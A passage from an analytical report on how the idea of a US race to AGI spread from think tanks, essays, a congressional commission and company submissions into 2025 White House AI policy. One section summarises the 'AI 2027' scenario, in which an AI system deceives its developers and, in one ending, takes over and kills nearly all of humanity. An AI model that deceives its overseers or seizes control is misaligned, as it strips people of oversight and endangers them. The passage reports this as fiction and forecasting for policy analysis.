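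Then they went into government. Matheny held several senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. He brought in Buchanan, who worked on the chip export controls and later became Biden's special adviser on AI. Khan went to the National Security Council and the Commerce Department. Tarun Chhabra, another CSET fellow, ran technology policy at the council and later joined Anthropic. Pirate Wires found that most of Biden's senior AI officials went on to universities and think tanks. Some went to AI companies.

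Matheny hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets agencies borrow experts from universities and non-profits. Critics saw a conflict of interest, partly because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. But documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that he had worked his whole career to ensure that "the United States — not China — leads the world in AI".

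Of the think tanks discussed here, CSET has the best-documented route into the White House, since its people held office and worked on the policy they had written about. It is less clear whether they brought the idea of an AGI race with them. Buchanan told Klein that he expected something like AGI within a few years. But when he and his colleagues argued publicly for chip controls, they mostly cited China's army and its surveillance of its own citizens. NSCAI's commissioners, including Matheny, had recommended much the same thing. Schmidt's and Open Philanthropy's channels into government both ran partly through Matheny.

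Matheny became head of RAND, the defence think tank, in 2022. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped to write Executive Order 14110. In a letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024), the Republican senator Ted Cruz summarised that report and demanded documents from Matheny. According to his summary, RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, above all for section 4, which requires companies to report large training runs. Cruz added that the order captured all six recommendations that a RAND official had made in testimony to the Senate. The official testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, when drafting must have been well under way, so the match may just mean that RAND was giving Congress and the White House the same advice.

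Matheny said openly that his staff at RAND had assisted the White House, and a RAND spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes Hiday as saying that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results.

Cruz is not a neutral witness. He thought the order was a plan to control speech, and he wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", though it had given RAND $16 million for work on advanced AI the year before. He also wrote that Matheny sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, but Anthropic says Matheny had left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Even so, RAND's admission that it contributed to the order is better evidence of influence than a shared phrase. But if RAND's researchers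 carried an idea into section 4, it was that monitoring compute is a good way to detect dangerous AI, which has little to do with a race to AGI.

RAND later took up the AGI race under its own name. Its staff published a paper on AGI and five national security problems in February 2025, and its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative commissioned a collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), with Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute. The contributors debated whether the greatest danger lay in the uncertain period before AGI or in the race itself. The commission's recommendation and the AI Action Plan were already public when the collection appeared.

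### The fellows in Congress

Politico's other investigation, in October 2023, was about staff paid by outsiders. More than a dozen fellows funded by Open Philanthropy were working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Fortune's summary of the investigation, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). The three senators closest to the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one of these fellows. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers, had one who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked in the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

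The Horizon Institute for Public Service made many of these placements. It started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, and Matheny sat on its board. Lazzaro described the operation as covert. That seems too strong for Horizon, at least by 2024, when its own website had a page introducing its fellows, which Cruz cited in his footnotes.

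Critics in Politico complained that the fellows steered Congress toward AI's long-term risks and away from rules that would bind companies sooner. The following year, Cruz complained that the same network would smother innovation and protect the big companies. Cruz and the Politico critics disagreed about nearly everything else, but they all thought the money was buying caution or regulation, and none of them accused the fellows of trying to start a race.

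Senator Rounds, who proposed the Pentagon's AGI committee in July 2025, had a funded fellow working on AI or a closely related subject in 2023. But the two events were nearly two years apart, and as a member of the Armed Services Committee he had plenty of other people telling him about AGI. Unless someone produces a draft or a name linking the fellow to the proposal, the connection amounts to little more than a coincidence.

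Open Philanthropy also funded the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank with many former defence officials, and the Institute for Progress, which works on speeding up science and construction. In January 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of CNAS proposed building security features into AI chips so that governments could enforce export rules on chips already sold. Fist then moved to the Institute for Progress, where he and his colleagues argued for faster permits and more electricity for American data centres. Khan also joined the institute after leaving government. The work on data centres resembles Biden's infrastructure order of January 2025 and parts of Trump's later policy, but many companies were asking for the same thing. The evidence that these two organisations carried the idea of an AGI race into policy is mostly the similarity between their proposals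 and what the government later did.

All of the chip proposals are also hard to trace to one group's ideas. The Washington Examiner noted that national security hawks and effective altruists both tend to favour export controls, as a way to limit what China's military can do with AI. An official who wants to slow the Chinese army and an official who expects superintelligence can sign the same rule, so we can't tell from the rule alone which of them wrote it or whose research they had read.

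### Investors and China hawks

Some of the people who talked most about beating China cared little about AI safety. In a June 2023 essay quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the investor Marc Andreessen called China winning "global AI dominance" the greatest single risk of AI. He dismissed fears of runaway machines and wanted American companies to build as fast as they could. His argument doesn't depend on AGI or on when it might arrive. It did reach the White House, since Sullivan conceded Andreessen's point about American technology in January 2025. This is a reported case of a serving official reading Andreessen, but it concerns his argument for American leadership rather than a race to AGI.

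Jacob Helberg, a former Google policy adviser, built a more organised group. It began as an informal supper club of technology investors and politicians who wanted a harder line on China, and later took money from Peter Thiel's venture firm. The Daily Herald called it one of the technology industry's most powerful lobbying forces in Washington and credited it with helping to draft and promote the law to force the sale of TikTok. The group therefore had a documented effect on legislation, unlike any of the AI essays, though that law concerned a video app. Helberg is relevant to AGI mainly because he was also on the US-China commission when it made its 2024 recommendation.

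### "Situational Awareness", June 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner was about 22 when he wrote "Situational Awareness", the essay that people in AI most often connect with the AGI race. He had worked for the FTX Future Fund, an effective altruist foundation, and then on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, until OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He published the essay, which is about 165 pages long, online two months later. He also started an investment firm that bets on the arrival of AGI, so he had a financial interest in people believing him.

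He wrote that between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI's models had gone from roughly the ability of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student. He attributed this partly to more computing power and better algorithms. By his estimate, each multiplied the effective computing power behind the best model by about 3.2 a year, so together they increased it about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He also counted gains from "unhobbling", his term for simple changes that let a model use abilities it already had, for example by working as an agent instead of answering one question at a time. If all this continued, he expected another jump of the same size by 2027, which he thought would probably take the models to AGI.

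The school comparison is the weak part of this argument. We can roughly measure the growth in computing power, but nobody has a scale on which a high-school student is one unit above a preschooler and an AI researcher is one unit above the student.

Aschenbrenner then predicted an intelligence explosion, in which companies would run hundreds of millions of copies of AGI to do AI research. At half an order of magnitude a year, algorithms would improve 100,000-fold in a decade. He thought the automated researchers could make that much progress in a year or less and so reach superintelligence soon after AGI. He conceded that a shortage of computing power for experiments might slow them down, but expected them to use the available computing power far better than people do.

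He then turned to war and geopolitics, comparing a lead of a year or two to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with newer technology destroyed a large Iraqi army with few losses of its own. "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage", he wrote, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take as the essence of the case for racing. He still considered China a serious competitor, because it could build power plants quickly and because American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that Chinese spies could steal them. He therefore argued that security mattered as much as speed.

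Aschenbrenner worried about losing control of AI. He thought the problem was solvable, but that solving it during an intelligence explosion would be very tense. He wanted a comfortable American lead partly so that the leader could slow down for a few months when it mattered, which would not be possible in a tight race.

He ended with what he called "the Project". He argued that no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence, and predicted that the government would realise this by 2027 or 2028 and take charge, perhaps through contracts like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He plainly welcomed the prospect. The essay contains all six claims that make up the race to AGI, including a date, a permanent winner and a demand for government action. Neither Biden's memorandum nor NSCAI's final report contains nearly as many.

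There is surprisingly little evidence of who read the essay, given its fame. Ivanka Trump recommended it to her followers on X in September 2024. She had been an adviser in her father's first term but held no office at the time of the post or later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write only that it has "reportedly been influential in US policy circles". The essay had been out for five months when the US-China commission published its recommendation, but SCSP's "Vision" and many statements from AI companies were also circulating by then. Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, were both saying in 2024 that democracies needed to build powerful AI before authoritarian states did.

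By the spring of 2025 the argument was widespread. In *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2025) conceded that building superintelligence was risky but added, "Letting China build it first is even riskier." This resembles Aschenbrenner's argument, but the resemblance does not show that Sexton drew on him, since anyone following the subject had by then heard the same claim from several sources.

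### "AI 2027" and the vice president

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published "AI 2027" with four co-authors in April 2025 through a small non-profit, the AI Futures Project. It tells a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company automates its own research, and China steals one of its models and stays a few months behind. The company's researchers then find signs that their newest system is deceiving them, and the people in charge have to decide whether to stop while China is so close.

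The story has two endings. In one, the fictional officials keep racing because they believe that otherwise "they will catastrophically lose to China", which leads to AI taking over and killing nearly all of humanity. In the other, they slow down, regain control and end up in a world that is "unimaginably amazing in almost every way". As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, Kokotajlo and his colleagues predict a race without recommending it.

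Lindsay thinks the scenario captures fears that defence intellectuals already shared, such as AI undermining nuclear deterrence. If he is right, some of the influence went from Washington to the essay. He also points out that weapons makers and the offices that buy from them gain from the prospect of a Chinese victory, whether or not they believe in it.

Vice President JD Vance gave the clearest evidence that someone in power had read any of this work. In a May 2025 interview, he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, who had recently been on Douthat's podcast. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, which could leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

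The best evidence that "AI 2027" reached a senior official is Vice President Vance's own account of reading it. But he gave the same answer that officials in the story give just before things go wrong. He may have reached that answer without "AI 2027". In February 2025, two months before it came out, he told a summit in Paris that the AI future would be won by building, not by fretting about safety.

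## Why did a congressional commission recommend a Manhattan Project for AGI?

Six months before Vance's interview, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) told Congress to race to AGI. Congress created the commission in October 2000 to study how trade and other dealings with China affect American security. Congressional leaders of both parties choose its 12 members, who hold hearings, travel and write an annual report.

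The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, published on 19 November 2024, made 32 recommendations and listed ten as the most important. The first was for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Some of the ten were ordinary China policy, such as customs duty on cheap parcels and more staff to enforce export controls. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

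The commissioners named two measures. The first was for Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and the funding to go with it, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies "and others". Congress funds defence and most other agency programmes one year at a time, so a company may hesitate to build a huge data centre for a customer whose budget could be gone the next year. A multiyear contract reduces that risk. The commissioners did not name a sum, a lead agency or a deadline.

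The second measure was a "DX" rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the higher of two grades in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which rests on the Defense Production Act, the law Biden had used to make companies report large training runs. A supplier has to fill DX orders first, then orders with the lower grade, DO, and then ordinary commercial orders. Suppose power companies have ordered all 100 of the large electrical transformers a factory makes in a year. If a contractor on the AGI programme places a DX order for 20, it buys the next 20 and the power companies wait.

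Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, wrote in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that the rating would put the government first in line for Nvidia's new chips, the chips already in cloud companies' data centres and even AI companies' models. It would not let the government seize private property, but he thought it came close to giving the government command over any resources the programme needed. However, a rating only changes the order in which buyers get chips, so it can't increase the supply. American priority law also doesn't apply to factories in Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made.

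### What the report says about China and AGI

*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the USCC's chapter on technology and the most likely place to find the commission's reasons, spends about 26 pages on AI. Those pages never mention AGI, which appears only in the recommendation at the front. Ball looked through the rest of the report, nearly 800 pages, and could not find "AGI" or "Manhattan Project."

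The commissioners cited China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. They also described a drive for self-sufficiency in chips, backed by more than $150 billion in state-led investment since 2014, and a campaign to bring AI into factories and the rest of the "real economy". China's army was buying AI mostly for drones and processing intelligence. This is good evidence that China was competing for AI leadership. The closest thing to a foundation for AGI was a national network for pooling computing power, but Chinese officials wanted it for the digital economy as a whole.

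Some of the evidence points away from a race to AGI. Chinese regulators made companies prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether their models gave "safe" answers, and the commissioners thought this censorship could hold the models back. A government racing to build AGI might have relaxed such rules.

The chapter's strongest claim about permanent advantage is about quantum computing, not AI. The USCC quoted Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, who said that the nation with quantum supremacy "will dominate the future of the global system". The commissioners wrote only that leadership in AI could "reshape the global balance of power".

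The chapter also contained mistakes that a specialist would have caught. It referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed (the first ChatGPT ran on a model called GPT-3.5). It called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model" and said that generative models "transmit algorithms into text". These errors don't show that the commission was wrong to think AGI would matter enormously, but they suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the chapter, even though it asked Congress for a national crash programme in the same field.

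The commission's hearings that year don't explain the recommendation. Only one of the six was about emerging technologies, and its three panels covered Chinese products in American networks, military uses of AI and quantum technology, and China's commercial progress. The transcript, the USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), lists nine witnesses. Five came from CSET, CNAS and RAND, which had all taken money from Open Philanthropy. In the chapter, the commissioners drew on these witnesses for subjects such as Chinese investment funds, online propaganda and quantum computing, even though the hearing would have been an easy way for the Open Philanthropy network to bring AGI to the commission.

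Jacob Helberg, the investors' organiser from the previous section, co-chaired the hearing. In his opening statement, he called AI "a factory for intelligence" that could "solve any puzzle", which is close to describing AGI, though he did not use the term. He also said that "parity means the West is losing", reasoning that China has four times as many people, so with equal technology it could have four times the output and perhaps four times the military. That is an argument for staying ahead indefinitely, whether or not anyone builds AGI.

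### How the commissioners defended it

The idea seems to have come from Michael Kuiken, a former Senate aide who was not yet on the list of commissioners at the February hearing. In a February 2025 interview with Axios, he recalled what he had told his colleagues "when I put this idea on the table". This fits Ball's suspicion that someone had added the recommendation to a report written without it, perhaps as a trial balloon. Ball thought its wording was unlike the rest of the report. In the version he quoted, which The Washington Times also printed, AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, while the commission's online text uses "surpass".

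Kuiken had told his colleagues to assume that they could be surprised at any time by how advanced China was, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to tell them. At a hearing on the report, he said that if China got to AGI first, the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage". Calling the disadvantage perpetual implied that the race would be decisive, a claim the commissioners had not made in their chapter.

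His argument has a real basis, since intelligence agencies do miss things and a late start could be damaging. But the same argument could be made about any technology in which China might secretly be ahead, and a lack of evidence could never count against it. It also doesn't account for how China might react to American policy. If Beijing was not racing to AGI in 2024, a public American programme to get there first would have given it a good reason to start.

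Helberg was more definite, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). He gave no evidence in the story, and the commission's chapter contains none. China may have been racing in secret, but the commission, which had received classified briefings, could have said that its evidence was secret and did not.

Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon. OpenAI had called for more government funding too, in a blueprint it released the week before. AI companies plainly stood to gain from the recommendation, though this doesn't prove that Palantir or OpenAI was behind it. As an example of how government and industry could work together, Helberg suggested faster permits for data centres. Companies already wanted these, and people could support them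 without believing in AGI.

Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, told Axios that he would worry most if America were "complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead". By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised the industry with a strong model. Schriver found the timing helpful because the new administration was considering tighter export controls.

Axios also asked whether anyone could control AGI. Kuiken answered instead about who should have it, saying he would "rather have the United States government with this capability" than China's. He added that there were "definitely risks along the way". The recommendation includes no safety tests, although Biden had ordered voluntary ones for frontier models less than four weeks earlier.

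### What Ball and other critics objected to

Ball's main complaint was that the commissioners had proposed something enormous and explained almost none of it. He doubted that very large general models would provide a decisive military advantage, since many of the uses described in the report, such as drones and target recognition, don't depend on them. He also raised many practical questions, including who would run the programme, whether the government would merge the leading companies, and whose technical approach would win if it did. Many of the companies' researchers are foreign citizens, and he asked whether they could stay. He pointed out that the government was trying to break up Google, the world's largest owner of computing power, while its own advisers wanted to enlist the big AI companies.

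Kuiken answered only a little of this in his interview. He said that the programme would have to use contracts with AI companies and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". Advisory bodies normally leave details to others, but some of Ball's questions are about whether the programme is a good idea at all, which contract officers can't settle later.

A different objection came from Matt Chessen, a RAND fellow and former diplomat, and Craig Martell, who had been the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. Both wanted a large national effort on AGI. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argued that AGI would be a general-purpose technology, useful in countless fields, like electricity or the computer. They called it "dangerous and misguided" to imagine a "wonder weapon" that gives its owner a decisive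 advantage simply by existing. On this view, the country that spreads AGI through its hospitals, schools, businesses and armed forces gains the most, even if another country builds it first.

They preferred the Apollo programme as a model because it was public and civilian. By their estimate, Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took about 0.4 percent of national output a year, or about $100 billion a year in today's economy. They wanted to spend money on education, safety research, power plants, shared data and alternatives to the dominant technical approach. They also feared that a secret military programme would make the public distrust AI. Their example was nuclear power, which they say killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years but which the public never stopped associating with the bomb.

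Chessen and Martell don't discuss a serious reply to the general-purpose argument, which is that AGI, unlike electricity, might be able to improve itself. If AGI can do AI research, its first owner might improve it so quickly that others never get the chance to catch up by spreading it more widely. The disagreement then depends on how fast AI can improve itself, which the commission did not examine either.

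Apollo is also an odd model for avoiding a race, since President Kennedy set its goal in order to beat the Soviet Union to the moon. Schmidt's earlier commission had rejected the moon comparison in 2021, arguing that AI has no single finish line.

### How well does the Manhattan Project comparison hold up?

The army kept the Manhattan Project secret even from most of Congress. The USCC announced its proposal in a public report and did not ask for secrecy, which would be hard to impose on AI in any case. The commission had reported that Chinese companies were building on openly available American models, and that a Chinese company on a US blacklist was renting access to Nvidia chips. Even the Manhattan Project's secrecy did not stop Soviet spies from getting enough information out of Los Alamos to help the Soviet Union test a bomb in 1949.

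The Manhattan Project had a single goal, to build an atomic bomb, and a test in New Mexico in July 1945 showed that it had succeeded. There is no such test for AGI. The commission's definition has two inconsistent criteria and does not provide one, so Congress would not know when the project it funded had succeeded.

Kuiken compared the programme to the Manhattan Project and Apollo because, as he correctly said, both relied on contracts with industry. DuPont, for instance, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, but the government owned the plant and the bombs. The USCC did not specify who would own an AGI built with public money, or whether its maker could sell it to other customers. Aschenbrenner had at least addressed this problem in "Situational Awareness", where he expected the government to take charge.

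The scientists who alerted President Roosevelt in 1939 feared a German bomb, and Germany did have a uranium programme. Late in 1944, Allied investigators found that the Germans were nowhere near a weapon, but the Manhattan Project continued. This precedent partly supports Kuiken's case, because the fear was reasonable when the work began. But it also shows that a crash programme can continue after the rival that justified it is no longer a threat. The commission also had less evidence than the physicists, since it could point to China's ambitions in AI but not to a Chinese AGI project.

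The history of the bomb is also awkward for Kuiken because being second, or even fifth, to build one did not put a country at a permanent disadvantage. America's monopoly lasted four years, and the USCC noted in its own chapter that China tested a bomb in 1964. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can answer that a lead in AGI would grow instead of shrinking, which may be right but would make the bomb a poor comparison.

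### What became of the recommendation

Nearly three months after the report was published, Axios could not name a bill to carry out its recommendation. Congress was busy with the budget, and the commissioners were still taking copies to lawmakers and officials. There is no public sign that Congress has since created or funded the programme. The closest measure it has passed is the section of the 2025 defence law that set up a Pentagon committee to study AGI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright adopted the Manhattan Project comparison, and the White House used it for its Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, but neither revived the commission's plan.

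A year after recommending a Manhattan Project for AGI, the commission had different priorities. In November 2025 its top recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. It also asked for another big technology programme, this time mainly for quantum computing. AI was secondary in its warning about what would follow for "whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)", quoted in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

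*Two Loops*, a USCC working paper from March 2026, still repeated the 2024 definition of AGI in a list of key concepts, but its argument was about industrial data. It warned that Chinese factories produce this data as they use AI, and that open models reduce the computing power needed to do so. China could therefore build up an advantage even if American controls on chips for training succeeded. This argument is very different from the view that whoever trains the first AGI wins.

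Kuiken's emphasis changed too. By August 2026 he was the commission's vice chair and was presenting its work on how China uses data. He told Reuters that Congress should adopt a national data strategy, which he called "our most important recommendation". The quotation is translated from *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), on the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha).

The commission published its next annual report, with 30 recommendations, on 18 November 2026. AI, chips and data security were prominent in it, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The topics listed for the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) include data and the "AI tech stack", the layers of hardware and software that AI runs on. The commissioners found that China's army was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips and that Chinese companies had used such chips remotely through data centres in Malaysia. They judged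 that America still had a significant lead in computing power, mainly because of export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*.

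## Which race does the 2025 AI Action Plan say America must win?

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, two months after the commission made its Manhattan Project proposal. He did not adopt it. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, and his officials took much of their later wording on AI from that order.

In the White House order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump attributed America's position in AI to free markets, research institutions and "entrepreneurial spirit". He wrote that to keep that position, developers had to build systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". "Situational Awareness" does not present chatbot bias as a reason for losing the race to AGI.

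Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, as quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan. The word "sustain" implies that America was already dominant, so Trump was describing a lead he wanted to enlarge.

### DeepSeek and the Paris speech

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, on the day of Trump's inauguration. A week later investors panicked, and the chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. David Sacks concluded that the race would be very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's AI order. The panic gave officials who already wanted fewer rules a Chinese competitor to point to, but it can't explain the talk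 of dominance in Executive Order 14179, which came four days earlier.

Vice President Vance took the same message to an AI summit in Paris on 11 February. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reports that he told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: making American AI the global "gold standard", avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias and helping workers. Hodges's *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025) notes that he also said safety concerns do not all "go out the window". More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not, the Associated Press (2025) reported.

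Vance said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military purposes, and he promised to block such efforts "full stop", according to the transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. Governments could already use the AI of 2025 for all three purposes.

Vance also said that AI "will never replace human beings", according to the extract printed in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*. That is hard to reconcile with a race to AGI. In the argument that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out, AGI leads to a decisive advantage by automating most or all labour, so someone who thinks AI will only assist workers has rejected the first step. But Vance may have been reassuring voters, and three months later he was discussing "AI 2027" with a newspaper columnist.

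### What OpenAI and Anthropic told the White House

The White House asked the public what the plan should contain, and in April it published more than 10,000 replies (White House, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic both said in theirs that something like AGI was close.

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in the company's 13 March submission that America's AI industry was approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The sentence combines a race to AGI with a race for AI leadership. China's 2030 goal concerns AI leadership, and Lehane gave no evidence that Beijing was trying to build AGI, though a hurried reader could easily think he had.

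He did not give a date for AGI, but he offered three "scaling principles" as reasons to expect fast progress. The first is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Multiplying the resources by ten would therefore always add the same amount of intelligence, and a rival with a tenth of America's resources would always be behind by that amount.

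Lehane added that OpenAI believed the value of each further step to be "super-exponential". If, for illustration, a model at step *n* were worth 2^(n²), a leader at step 2 would have something worth 8 times what a rival has at step 1. At steps 4 and 3, the factor would be 128. A constant gap in intelligence could therefore become a growing gap in wealth or power. Lehane did not draw this conclusion, and he offered no evidence for the claim about value. His second principle, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, counts against that conclusion, because followers soon get cheaply what the leader paid a lot for.

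A week earlier, Anthropic (2025) had used the term "powerful AI" instead of AGI, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks. It said such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Elsewhere in the submission, it said powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Anthropic's public summary was more definite about the early date, saying the company expected such systems in "late 2026 or early 2027".

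The two companies used DeepSeek's R1 to make different points. Lehane thought it was at best as capable as several American models, and called it "a gauge of the state of this competition" which showed that America's lead is "not wide and is narrowing". Anthropic's staff asked R1 about biological weapons and found that it answered most of their questions, even when the malicious intent was obvious. They wanted the government to be able to test the next such model quickly, whichever country it came from, though they did not think R1 itself was a threat to national security.

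They also disagreed about what the government should try to win. Anthropic wanted a "durable lead in frontier AI development", and asked for tighter chip controls, better protection against theft and 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027. It expected training a single frontier model to take about five gigawatts. Anthropic's goal is fairly close to a race to AGI, though a "durable" lead need not be permanent. Lehane also wanted to deny chips to China, but he devoted more of his export proposals to "winning diffusion", or getting as much of the world as possible to build on American AI. He used a sales term, "Total Addressable Market", for the whole world except China and its few allies.

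OpenAI's web summary of the submission, as it stood in June 2026, puts less emphasis on AGI. Lehane had written of the freedom to benefit "from AGI", while the summary uses the phrase "from AI as it advances" (OpenAI, 2025).

The White House heard the companies' views. Lehane called the administration "incredibly accessible", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. After the plan came out, Anthropic wrote that many of its recommendations reflected the company's own submission. For example, Anthropic had asked for spying on rivals' AI development to become a top priority, and the plan recommends gathering intelligence about foreign frontier projects. But Biden had ordered a review of the same subject in 2024, so the idea was not Anthropic's alone. The plan also leaves out Anthropic's reason for treating these measures as urgent, its expectation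 that powerful AI would arrive within about two years.

### "The largest AI ecosystem"

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, a day after the order's deadline. Trump promoted it at an event called "Winning the AI Race". According to FedScoop (2025), the hosts were the All-In Podcast, on which Sacks is a regular presenter, and the Hill & Valley Forum, which Jacob Helberg had helped to build.

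Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, signed the introduction with Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They wrote that the country was in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. Whoever had "the largest AI ecosystem", they explained, would set standards for the whole world and gain "broad economic and military benefits". (On its website for the *AI Action Plan*, the White House changed "military" to "security".)

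The Action Plan does not define "ecosystem", but it calls for the world to adopt American technology "from our advanced semiconductors to our models to our applications". The reasoning, familiar from other technologies, is that adoption encourages more adoption. Suppose a hospital abroad buys American chips, trains its staff on the accompanying software and builds its records system on an American model. The next hospital can hire people who already know these tools, so it buys the same ones. A Chinese supplier then has to be good enough to justify switching. Official standards also tend to follow whatever most people already use.

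This kind of advantage can last for decades, but it doesn't depend on being the first to reach a particular level of ability. The work of building the largest ecosystem also never ends, because the second largest can keep growing. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio still compared their race to the space race, which had a finish line.

The vocabulary in the plan's first half fits their definition. These counts cover Trump's opening quotation, the introduction and the first of the plan's three pillars, but not headings or footnotes.

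| Term | Times | Use |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, or artificial general intelligence | 0 | |
| Superintelligence | 0 | |
| Race, including "raced" | 8 | Six times in the introduction, once about the space race |
| Dominance | 4 | Only in Trump's quotation and the introduction |
| China or Chinese | 2 | Both in one recommendation, on testing Chinese models |
| Adoption | 13 | Mostly of AI by companies, agencies and the armed forces |

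The headings of the other two pillars don't mention AGI or superintelligence either. Biden's officials had also avoided both terms in the 2024 memorandum, along with the word "race". Trump's officials introduced the idea of a race but didn't describe it as a race to AGI.

The introduction also does not mention China, but later parts of the plan do. The second pillar opens by comparing America's stagnant power supply with China's fast-growing grid, and the third has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

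The AI Action Plan stops using the word "dominance" once the recommendations of its first pillar begin. Those recommendations cover worker training, scientific data and government purchasing, and most of them would make sense even if there were no AI race.

### Giving models away and getting people to use them

The AI Action Plan departs most clearly from a race to AGI in its support for open models, which anyone can download and modify. It says America should have leading open models "founded on American values", and that such models have "geostrategic value" because companies and researchers around the world might adopt them as standards.

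The plan's call for more open models would worry someone racing to AGI, because once a developer has published a model's weights, a Chinese laboratory can run the model, study it and build on it without stealing anything. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some people in the administration were concerned that China was benefiting from shared American work. But the plan lets developers choose between open and closed release, so a company that built AGI could still keep it to itself. The policy conflicts with a race to AGI only if the best models are open.

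The more likely reason for supporting open models is competition for users. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) points out that researchers and companies in many countries already relied on Chinese open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Governments that wanted more control over their technology also had reason to prefer an open model to a contract with an American provider.

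The AI Action Plan says AI was held back by "not necessarily the availability of models" but slow adoption, especially in large organisations such as hospitals. In a race to AGI, the quality of the best model is nearly all that matters. The plan instead suggests that better models might not help much until people use the ones they have, which is close to Jake Sullivan's complaint about leaving the best team off the field. It also asks the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to compare how far America and its adversaries have adopted AI in their national security establishments, whereas a country racing to AGI would first compare how good the models were.

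The third pillar is about selling American AI abroad. The officials wanted to turn America's lead in data centres, chips and models into "an enduring global alliance", and on the same day Trump signed an order to promote exports of these technologies as a package. The officials also promised to enforce chip export controls more strictly, though the administration's decisions on selling chips to China were later disputed.

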